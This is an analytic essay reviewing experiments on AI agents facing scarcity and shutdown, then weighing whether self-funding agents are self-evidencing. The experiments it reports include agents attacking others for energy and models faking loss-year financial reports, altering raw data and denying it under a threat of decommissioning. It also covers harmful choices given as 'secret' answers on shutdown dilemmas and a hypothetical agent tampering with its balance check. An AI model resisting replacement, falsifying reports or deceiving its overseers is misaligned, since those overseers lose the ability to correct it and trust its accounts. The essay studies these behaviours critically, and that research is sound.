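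The prompt did not set survival as a goal, but it said that an agent without energy would "die" and described the attack as a way to "attack and kill" others. It also listed each agent's age as "steps survived" and asked for the agent's thoughts and feelings. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder words for the attack and found similar behaviour, but the rest of the wording still suggested a story about staying alive.

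In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami ran it with the standard prompt and again with one added sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." The percentages they report fit six trials for each model and prompt, which gives these counts:

| Model | Attacks, standard prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Trials with sharing, standard prompt | Trials with sharing, "game" prompt |
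|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials with the standard prompt and 16.7 per cent with the game prompt. With so few trials, a gap that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the change of prompt had no effect. Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in 12 trials, but a model that attacks a fifth of the time could also produce that result.

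Masumori and Ikegami see "genuine survival instincts" in these results and say that larger models are more aggressive, but their counts fit neither claim well. Five of the eight models never attacked, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away when it had almost none. Agents have also cooperated in other simulated worlds with scarce resources. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents with limited energy and lifespans developed cooperative norms, a division of labour and attempts at government.

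Masumori and Ikegami also tested whether agents would risk death to complete an assigned task. They told agents to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the agents had to cross poison that would kill them "soon", compliance fell to a third for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. But these agents might have turned back because they predicted they would die before getting the treasure, so turning back is not clear evidence that they put survival above the task.

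GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which walked into the poison in every trial, are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attacked a neighbour for energy in half of its trials in the other test, but if it had a survival instinct, an instruction to fetch treasure was enough to override it.

### Threats of dismissal

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, threatened models with replacement rather than running out of energy. They had four models act as a company's financial manager and report its results for five successive years. The company made money in the first two years and lost money in the next three, and the researchers warned in the prompt that the board would decommission the manager after repeated losses.

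Each model went through the five years five times, producing 20 reports for each year. All 40 reports for the profitable years were accurate. In the three loss-making years, the models invented a profit in 7, then 10, then 14 of the 20 reports. They often altered the raw data to match. When Lu and colleagues asked about the changes, every model except GLM-4.5 denied making any.

The models' written reasoning refers to keeping the job, so the threat probably played a part. But the experiment included no case where the company lost money and the manager's job was safe, and a model might also invent a profit to please the board. The prompt also came close to suggesting the method. It told the model, as a secret, that the board would compare the report with the raw data but nobody would monitor what the model did to the data.

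In one follow-up, Lu and colleagues told the model that it would also lose its position if it failed to act fairly. GLM-4.5 then stopped faking reports, but Gemini 2.5 Pro faked them in all five repeats. A manager that cared only about its position might still fake reports if it expected no one to find out.

Lu and colleagues also built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas in which the ethical choice leads to the AI system's shutdown and the harmful one keeps it running. They asked each model for one answer to show to users and another giving its "true inner thoughts", which nobody would ever know. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 per cent of its public answers and 92.7 per cent of its secret ones. The figures for Claude Opus 4.1 were 1.5 and 2.9 per cent, though it refused to answer about a third of the time.

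Lu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models may hide their real preferences. It could also come from the request. A writer asked for a character's public statement and secret thoughts would naturally make them differ, since otherwise there would be no point in the secret. Three small models also answered the dilemmas in the ordinary way, with a single answer, and their rates of harmful choices were much lower:

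| Model | Public answer | Secret answer | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.3% | 45.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.1% | 14.0% | 6.3% |

Asking for two answers more than doubled the rate even in the answers meant for users, which concealment does not easily explain. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish what a model's real thoughts are.

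In their last experiment, they compared each of these small models' internal activity when it wrote self-preserving answers with its activity when it did not, and extracted the difference as a persona vector. Adding this vector while Qwen3-8B worked on the dilemmas raised its share of harmful choices from 8.8 to 29.2 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 3.1 per cent. Something in the model that corresponds to self-preservation therefore affects its choices. The effect was much weaker in the other two models.

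### When thinking costs energy

In the simulation that Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Energy Society*, the price of a model call depends on how much the model writes and how large it is:

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*

*T* is the number of tokens generated, including reasoning, and *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters. Generating a thousand tokens used 30 units of energy for a 4-billion-parameter model and 45 for a 9-billion-parameter model. Five small open models earned energy by answering multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, for up to 30 rounds. The prompt described staying active as their main motivation. An agent that ran out of energy could start again if another agent donated some to it.

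When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run. The two larger ones always ran out of energy, after 14 and 5.2 rounds on average. They gained only 0.55 and 0.38 units for each unit they used.

Hansen and colleagues then charged every model the same price per token. They write in their summary that the larger models still spent more than they earned, but in their detailed results all five models made a profit. Dividing the energy each model spent by its price per token also gives a rough estimate of how much it wrote:

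| Model | Tokens per round, size-based price | Tokens per round, uniform price | Earned per unit spent, size-based price | Earned per unit spent, uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4,200 | 4,400 | 1.39 | 2.67 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 3,500 | 3,700 | 1.13 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,700 | 4,700 | 1.42 | 2.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,800 | 7,600 | 0.55 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10,000 | 10,200 | 0.38 | 1.51 |

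When the models worked, they wrote almost exactly as much even if each token used three times as much energy. Qwen3.5-9B used about 10,000 tokens a round both when it had ample energy and when the higher rate put it within a few rounds of deactivation. The agents knew their energy level and how much energy each token used. The two larger models sat out more rounds at the higher rate, but their reasoning was no shorter in the rounds they worked. This agrees with Li's results, where frugality did not depend on how much energy was left.

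A self-funding agent may therefore not earn back the extra cost of a larger model, which supports Automaton's switch to a cheaper model when money is short. However, the comparison covers only models of 4 to 9 billion parameters answering exam questions, and an agent using a much stronger model might win work that a small model cannot do.

Changing the stated goal had a larger effect than changing the price. When Hansen and colleagues asked agents to maximise the group's total energy, Gemma4-E4B spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations, nearly all of them to revive the two larger models, and ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs. With a selfish goal and the same prices, it had never donated or run out. Changing one sentence of the prompt led the agent to risk its own deactivation, even though the prompt still named staying active as its main motivation. Agents rarely harmed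 one another. When they were able to spoil a job for everyone else, only one agent did so, four times in all.

### Imitation as an explanation

People write a great deal about death, hunger and losing their jobs, and language models learn from that writing. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that a model which pleads for its existence is recombining traces of what people have written about survival. A model can make such a plea without having anything at stake.

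In one experiment, 12 models received three versions of a shutdown message, ten times each. One was neutral, one followed a fictional history of the model's reasoning, and one began with a reminder that the model has no self, goals or continuity. The fictional history increased self-preservation language in 10 of the 12 models, and the reminder reduced it in most of them. This shows that such language depends heavily on what comes before it. It is weaker evidence about why models produce the language, because telling a model that it has no goals could also discourage it from expressing a goal it had. The automatic scoring also counted words, not actions such as the file changes that models made in the financial test.

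Masumori and Ikegami, who believe that models have a survival instinct, give nearly the same account of where it comes from. They think models absorb survival strategies from human text. The disagreement is over whether models have thereby acquired a drive of their own or are playing a role when the context calls for it.

The framing results favour the second view. GPT-4o mostly stopped attacking when the world was called a game, even though the rules and the energy at stake were the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often either way. GPT-4o's change is not decisive evidence, because an agent that cared about survival might reasonably attack less once it learned that the danger was only a game.

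The differences between models also suggest that scarcity does not create the behaviour. Every pair of agents on the bare grid faced the same shortage, but GPT-4o killed while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared. Human writing contains characters who kill and characters who sacrifice themselves, so imitation can explain either behaviour, with each company's later training determining which sort of character its model tends to play. Because it can explain both, the imitation account hardly predicts what any particular model will do.

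Zhang and Shang's results are harder to explain as a reaction to dramatic words. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference, while removing the consequence of reaching zero almost ended the transfers. Donations in the Energy Society likewise stopped when no agent risked running out. These agents were responding to the rules of their world, but they learned those rules from text, and a person in their place would also stop sending aid that nobody needed. The results rule out a crude version of the imitation account, in which certain words trigger certain responses, but not one in which models imitate how people reason about scarce resources.

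An imitated concern can still do harm, and it can be more than superficial. The altered accounts would mislead a real board whatever led the model to alter them. Children learn to fear traffic from other people, but the fear is still their own, partly because it persists when someone describes the road differently. Judging by these experiments, most models' concern for their survival is much less stable, since a sentence about a game or a shared goal can remove it.

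The experiments could hardly have produced a more stable disposition, because they changed what the models read and did not retrain them. When a model's energy ran low, it did what it was already disposed to do. Creating a new disposition would take many rounds of training or selection in which models that managed their energy badly left no successors, as happened to the nodes of EternalSeedBox.

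## Would depending on income make an agent self-evidencing?

Some researchers think that scarcity is what separates today's AI systems from living agents. *AGI Needs Hunger* calls current systems "fundamentally unmotivated", because they pursue objectives that people specify and are under no pressure of their own to persist. An agent that has to earn its running costs seems to be under just that pressure. In the terms of the free energy principle, the argument for calling it self-evidencing goes like this:

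1. A system is self-evidencing if it acts so as to keep gathering evidence for a model under which it exists.
2. A model of a self-funding agent gives a high probability to the agent having money, so a positive balance is evidence for that model.
3. The agent acts so as to keep its balance positive.
4. The agent has something to lose, because it stops existing when it can no longer pay.
5. Therefore, the agent is self-evidencing.

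On a permissive reading of premise 1, anything that persists as the same kind of thing counts as self-evidencing. The argument then succeeds, but income is irrelevant to it, because an agent funded by its developers persists too. For income to matter, the conclusion has to hold on the demanding reading, which requires a system to look ahead and have something to lose.

### A bank balance as an observation

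The simplest way to model premise 2 is to suppose that the agent checks its account once a day and sees one of two things, "funded" or "unfunded". An agent of this kind nearly always has money while it is running, so let the probability of "funded" be 0.99. The surprise of each observation, in nats, is then

−ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 for "funded", and −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 for "unfunded".

Premise 2 is true. An empty account is an atypical state for this agent, as a low body temperature is for a mammal, so the agent keeps its surprise low by staying solvent.

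But suppose a one-line script pays for a server from its owner's account on the first of every month. Over 100 days its observation is "funded" every time, for a total surprise of about 1 nat. An agent that looks for customers, cuts its costs and saves for bad weeks might still run out of money on two of the 100 days, which would bring its total to about 10.2 nats. The script does better by this measure, although it does nothing to obtain the money. Low surprise therefore doesn't show that a system maintained itself, only that someone paid the bills on time.

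A theorist could add customers' payments to the observations. The script would then have high surprise, because it never receives payments. But the difference would arise because the theorist chose to model an agent that earns, and the formula would work equally well for a model of one that doesn't.

An agent could also lower its surprise without paying anything. If it came to expect poverty and gave "funded" a probability of 0.01, an empty account would carry only 0.01 nats of surprise. It could also tamper with its balance check, much like the cleaning robot in Kiefer's *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), which deactivates its camera because it gets its reward whenever its sensors register no mess. If the agent replaced the check with a line that always reported "funded", it would see nothing surprising until its host shut it down.

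### Acting on the balance

The script satisfies premise 3 only trivially, because it has just one possible action. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, would class it with the coupled pendulums as mere active inference. Their example of adaptive active inference is a simulated bacterium that compared the expected free energy of different actions and so learned to steer by the chemicals around it, as real bacteria do.

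The bank-balance model can represent such a comparison. Suppose an agent can take steady work that gives it a 95 per cent chance of being funded next month, or a gamble that gives it a 60 per cent chance. The expected surprise is

- 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 4.6 ≈ 0.24 nats for the steady work, and
- 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 4.6 ≈ 1.85 nats for the gamble.

The agent takes the steady work. (A full calculation would also include the value of what the agent might learn from each option.) A language-model agent can make this sort of choice, so it can satisfy premise 3 in a way that the script does not. But this ability doesn't come from needing an income, since the same model could plan its owner's holiday just as well.

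Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that language models were already close to being active inference agents. In their account, a model's outputs are the active states of its Markov blanket, and its training text is its sensory input. The outputs affect the world, for example when people carry out a plan that a model wrote, and some of the effects appear in later training data. Models lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to tighten as companies trained models on earlier models' outputs or on conversations with users, and perhaps eventually let them learn continuously.

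Earning an income seems to be another way to close the loop. An agent might publish an essay, make a sale and then read its new balance. But what it learns goes into its files and prompts, and its weights don't change. Kulveit and colleagues regard learning from the prompt alone as a minimal version of the loop.

Closing the loop also wouldn't necessarily make the agent pursue money. Kulveit and colleagues predict that a model in a closed loop would learn to change the world to match its predictions, and a language model's predictions are about text. Text about a bankrupt agent can be as predictable as text about a rich one. Kiefer imagines a powerful next-token predictor that takes control of resources so that it receives only easily predicted inputs. Such a system would need its server, so it might seek an income, but as a means of getting predictable text.

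### Artificial hunger

Premise 4 is supposed to supply the missing motive, since an agent that will stop if it runs out of money has a reason to care about money. This is the "artificial hunger" that *AGI Needs Hunger* calls for.

Hunger is more than scarcity, because it makes an animal look for food. When the credit on a prepaid electricity meter runs out, the supply is cut off, but the lamps in the house do nothing to get more. In the Energy Society simulation, one model kept writing about 10,000 tokens a round even when it was close to running out. Automaton's survival tiers are closer to hunger, because they make the agent cut its spending and look for work.

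*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that adding any single ingredient would be enough. It discusses an experiment in which living neurons controlled an engineered body. The neurons processed signals, but the system showed no sign of having its own purposes. The paper concludes that things are good or bad for an organism because of the metabolic organisation of the whole, and that living tissue doesn't carry this organisation into a machine. Making an agent depend on an account balance probably wouldn't supply it either.

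The neuroscientist Anil Seth also defends a biological view of consciousness, but *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) quotes him as allowing that physical robots could have "real though non-biological forms of homeostasis", meaning regulation that keeps some quantity within limits. Those robots have bodies that need energy and must stay intact, whereas an agent on a rented server has no body to maintain and its need for energy affects it only through the bills it has to pay.

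### Buying upkeep and rebuilding oneself

National Grid's control centre balances Britain's electricity supply against demand, and it runs on electricity itself. If it failed at this job, its backup generators would keep it running for a while, and then it would stop. So its continued operation depends on its own success, much as a self-funding agent's does.

Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, uses this example to show that the activities of such a system can depend on one another without its existence depending on them. The centre's transistors and copper wires stay intact without power, and it can carry on as before once the supply returns. A bacterium has to stay active to exist, because its enzymes and membrane constantly break down and only the metabolism they make possible replaces them. Nave adds that the water cycle also consists of processes that depend on one another, yet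 we no longer think of the weather as an agent.

A self-funding agent resembles the control centre. Its work earns the money that keeps it working, but its files and its host's chips would exist without that work.

One reply is that it shouldn't matter that an agent buys its upkeep, since animals also live on what others make and a person with a pacemaker depends on a factory. Nave, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Nicholson, answers that food becomes part of the animal, whereas fuel passes through an engine and leaves its structure unchanged. A solar panel that turns to follow the sun spends all its activity on gathering energy, but it stays intact when fog blocks the light.

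An agent's rent helps pay to replace worn-out disks, but the host replaces disks for all its customers and would continue if this agent left. An agent that owned its machines and paid technicians to replace each part as it failed would be a better candidate for self-evidencing. Its hardware would then depend on its activity, although the hardware would decay over years and the technicians would do all the rebuilding. No agent in the experiments so far has owned the machines it runs on.

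Nave mainly criticizes the free energy principle itself. The principle treats a thing as a set of parts whose relations are fixed and whose states keep returning to characteristic values. That fits a Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that rise when a steam engine runs too fast and close its valve. The governor counts as inferring the engine's speed if we treat the angle of the arms as the internal state, and the engine counts as inferring the governor's state if we treat the speed as internal instead. Neither description is wrong, but neither includes metabolism, because a governor exists whether or not the engine is running. The mathematics describes how a structure channels activity but leaves out how activity rebuilds the structure, which has to keep happening in an organism.

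Nave accepts that minimising prediction error can help an organism find food in time, but objects that it cannot explain why there is a creature that needs food in the first place. Likewise, even perfect forecasting of an AI agent's income would only be a means of self-maintenance, and something else would have to make the agent self-maintaining.

Another objection is that organisms do not keep returning to the same states. Embryos develop and caterpillars become butterflies, and Nave argues that no fixed set of equations could specify in advance everything a creature might become. Kiverstein and colleagues think the principle may still hold, because it might apply to systems that keep forming and dissolving patterns without settling into any of them. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has built the models that would show this. Nave extended the critique to book length in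 *A Drive to Survive* (2025).

None of this rules out artificial life. For Nave, metabolism requires real matter and energy to rebuild the system, but not the particular chemicals in our cells. A simulated enzyme doesn't rebuild anything physical. Kiefer sets a related condition, "mortal" computation, in which the software can't outlast its hardware because the physics of the machine directly carries out the thinking. Meeting either condition would require a different kind of machine from a rented server, however much income the agent earned.

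### Whether the principle describes or explains

Defenders of the free energy principle can answer that Nave expects too much of it. Critics had accused its supporters of confusing the map with the territory, or mistaking features of a scientific model for features of the thing it represents. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reply that the principle is a tool for modelling things *as if* they made inferences. They argue that interacting systems come to reflect each other, as the coupled pendulums do, so one can serve as a rough map of the other. A scientist who uses the principle is therefore mapping something that itself behaves like a map, and using the mathematics doesn't involve confusing the two.

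This seems right as a defence of the mathematics. The laws of motion apply to both cats and stones, and nobody objects that they don't explain what is special about cats. But the defence doesn't support the argument from income. If the description fits anything with a suitable boundary, we learn nothing new about a self-funding agent from the fact that it fits the agent too.

Ramstead and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a system that estimates statistics about another system holds probabilistic beliefs by mathematical definition. In this thin sense, even a governor has beliefs. Nave thinks such claims leave supporters with an unattractive choice. They can say either that talk of purposes is only a convenient way to describe systems, including people, or that purposes are real and pendulums have them, which Nave calls animism.

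Kiverstein and colleagues take neither option. They reject the view that the principle is only a tool for prediction and want its models to represent a real property that some systems have and others lack. They explain this property using enactive cognitive science, which grounds minds in the activity by which living things sustain themselves. So even these supporters would need to know what the agent's activity sustains before they could say whether it was an agent in the full sense.

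### Starting again from files

The claim in premise 4 that an agent stops existing when it can't pay is open to doubt. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that cutting the power does not kill the hardware, which merely stops carrying out instructions. The agent can start again as long as its files survive. Suzuki's blockchain agent needed two restarts from its host computer during a test of just over two days, and it continued the same record each time. If an agent loses nothing by stopping, it has no stake in staying solvent.

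But an agent can lose a lot by stopping. It may lose its key, and therefore its money, or any memories it formed since its last backup. Someone else may register its lapsed web address, its customers may go elsewhere, and a platform may refuse to reopen its account. The key matters even more for Suzuki's agent, because the program computes the weights of its small neural network from the private key. Anyone with the key can regenerate the weights, but if every copy of the key disappeared, nobody could continue the agent's signed history.

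Some animals can also shut down and restart. A dried-out tardigrade, a microscopic animal that lives in moss, can show no measurable metabolism for years and revive when it gets wet. Since we still think tardigrades have something to lose, being able to restart doesn't by itself show that a software agent has nothing to lose.

These replies show that an agent can lose something for good, but precariousness also requires that the agent was renewing its own parts. A vase can break beyond repair, yet it isn't precarious in this sense because it never renewed its parts.

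This distinction helps with agents whose designers have programmed them to die. If we delete the rule that stops an automaton when its balance reaches zero, it still has to pay its host or lose its server, so it depended on money with or without the rule. If we delete the "metabolic" charge from Suzuki's agent, it runs as before, with one less reason to halt. Cells have programmed death too, but a cell without it would still fall apart if it starved. Programmed death therefore doesn't make an agent precarious. Rent comes closer, because the agent loses its right to use the server unless it keeps paying, but missing a payment ends the contract without damaging the server.

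### Solvency as a means

Even if an agent would lose something irreplaceable by running out of money, it might try to avoid this only so that it could finish its job. Nave quotes the philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich on why a theory of regulation can't rule this out. Such a theory defines the "goal" of a regulating mechanism as the range within which it keeps some quantity, whether a designer chose that range or the system's own survival requires it.

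In the bank-balance model, the 0.99 plays this role. A mammal's expected temperature reflects what its enzymes can tolerate, but the agent's number is supplied by a developer or theorist. If we change it to 0.5, both observations have a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and the model describes an agent that is indifferent to money, although the rent hasn't changed.

The best reply is that selection can favour persistence whatever the task. Suppose that 95 of 100 agents stop when their work is done, and the other five keep going because of a quirk in their notes. If half of the remaining agents in the first group finish each month, only about three are left after five months, and the five make up 63 per cent of those still running. Nobody gave them survival as a task, and no agent needed to copy itself. Copying would speed up the change, because agents that persist have more time to copy themselves.

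People's wish to live also came from selection, so an origin outside the agent can't disqualify the goal. But selection also produces persistent things that have no goals. Chain letters, for example, spread for decades because people made more copies of the versions that threatened bad luck. Selection can explain why an agent keeps going when no task requires it, but whether its continued existence matters to it depends on what kind of system was being selected.

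We also should not require an agent to put survival above everything else. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and salmon die after spawning. Kiefer argues that the essence of agency is not preserving oneself no matter what, at least if the self is defined narrowly. An agent that shut itself down to complete a task might therefore still have a stake in its own survival. To find out, we would have to see how it behaved when the task did not require shutting down.

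### Which self the income preserves

So far we have assumed that we know what "the agent" is. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, find it hard to say even for ChatGPT. It might be the text that passes through the model, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which does not depend on what it runs or on whether it runs anything. This problem doesn't arise for a bacterium, because its metabolism makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The problem also arises over time, when one model's actions affect the next model's training. Kulveit and colleagues think this loop makes a single agent only if successive models are similar enough to "self-identify" with one another.

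How surprising an event is depends on whether the self is a single copy of the agent or its whole lineage. Suppose an agent has two copies, each with an independent 0.99 chance of being funded. Running out of money carries 4.6 nats of surprise for a copy. For the lineage, what matters is whether at least one copy has money, which has a probability of 0.9999 and so carries almost no surprise. An EternalSeedBox node that gives away its last Bitcoin acts against its own model but consistently with the lineage's.

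Markov blankets do not settle the question, because we can draw them in several places. Nave points out that if we draw an animal's boundary around its nervous system, body temperature and air temperature are both outside it, and the theory gives no special importance to the body. If we draw the boundary around a language model alone, the wallet is part of the environment, but if we draw it around the model, scaffold and wallet together, the balance is an internal state, like blood sugar.

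A vague boundary doesn't rule out autonomy. Kiverstein and colleagues note that an insect colony can be autonomous without any material boundary. But the argument from income works only if the money preserves the same self that earns it. For most of the agents in these experiments, the money can preserve only the running process and its files. The model does the reasoning that earns the money, and it would be unchanged if the agent went bankrupt.

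### Whether a firm is self-evidencing

A firm also has to earn its running costs or close, so on the permissive reading it is self-evidencing. Kiverstein and colleagues quote Friston and Klaas Stephan's claim that the principle covers everything "from single-celled organisms to social networks".

Firms do surprisingly well on the demanding reading. A firm forecasts its income and changes its plans when the forecast is bad. It also has to renew its parts, because staff leave and machines wear out, and it spends its revenue on hiring and repairs. If it stops paying wages, its people leave for other jobs within months and take their knowledge with them. A firm that has lost its staff this way is much harder to restart from its files than a software agent.

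Many of us would still hesitate to say that a firm has an interest in its own survival apart from the interests of its people. If it closes, the founders may be relieved and the staff may find better jobs, and it is not obvious that anything else is worse off. If firms have no such interest, then needing an income does not give a system one, since a firm needs income at least as much as an agent does. If firms do have one, it is probably because they keep rebuilding themselves out of new people and equipment, which self-funding agents hardly do.

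When we say that a firm wants to survive, we can usually explain this by what its owners and employees want. But an agent that runs without staff has no employees whose wishes could explain its behaviour. A developer may still have told it to stay solvent, or token holders may hope to profit from it. If there are no such people, we can explain its behaviour only by its training, its instructions and any selection it has undergone.

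### Goals of its own

Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions for being an autonomous agent and conclude that language models fail two of them and partly fail the third. Their paper is about models like ChatGPT, which earn nothing, so one can ask how much an income would help:

| Condition | Why ChatGPT falls short, according to Barandiaran and Almendros | What an income would change |
|---|---|---|
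| Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself | People and outside tools maintain it | The agent would sustain its process and files, but not its model |
| Normativity: its own conditions of survival make things good or bad for it | It is not at risk of decay, and developers set its objectives | The agent could lose its server, but this would matter to it only if something made it care |
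| Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of what it does | It mostly reacts to prompts | Very little, since a timer and saved notes let an agent start work with or without an income |

Income helps most with the first condition, although only in part. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a hospital patient. A nurse may do everything the patient needs to survive, but the patient is not the one doing it. The OpenLife agents were in a similar position when they ran on an allowance. An agent that earned its own income would do at least some of the work of keeping itself running.

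The second condition concerns goals, and being self-evidencing does not satisfy it. The free energy principle treats the states that a system tends to occupy as its preferences, whether they come from a metabolism, a developer's prompt or the length of a pendulum. Kiverstein and colleagues, who defend the principle, acknowledge that it needs enactive cognitive science to explain how anything can have meaning for an agent. A system with goals of its own could be self-evidencing, but being self-evidencing would not be what gave it those goals.

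They think an artificial agent without a metabolism might instead get goals by acquiring habits. A habit sustains itself when the processes that produce it depend on its being performed regularly. Such a habit, like smoking, need not help a creature survive. Once an agent has such habits, situations can be good or bad for it depending on whether they let the habits continue.

OpenLife's sami, which wrote 170 essays and made one sale, may have come closer to this than to self-maintenance. It read its notes about writing essays and then wrote more. But a habit in Kiverstein and colleagues' sense must also be precarious, meaning that it dies out without practice. If sami stopped writing for a year, its notes would still be on the disk, and it could take up the habit again.
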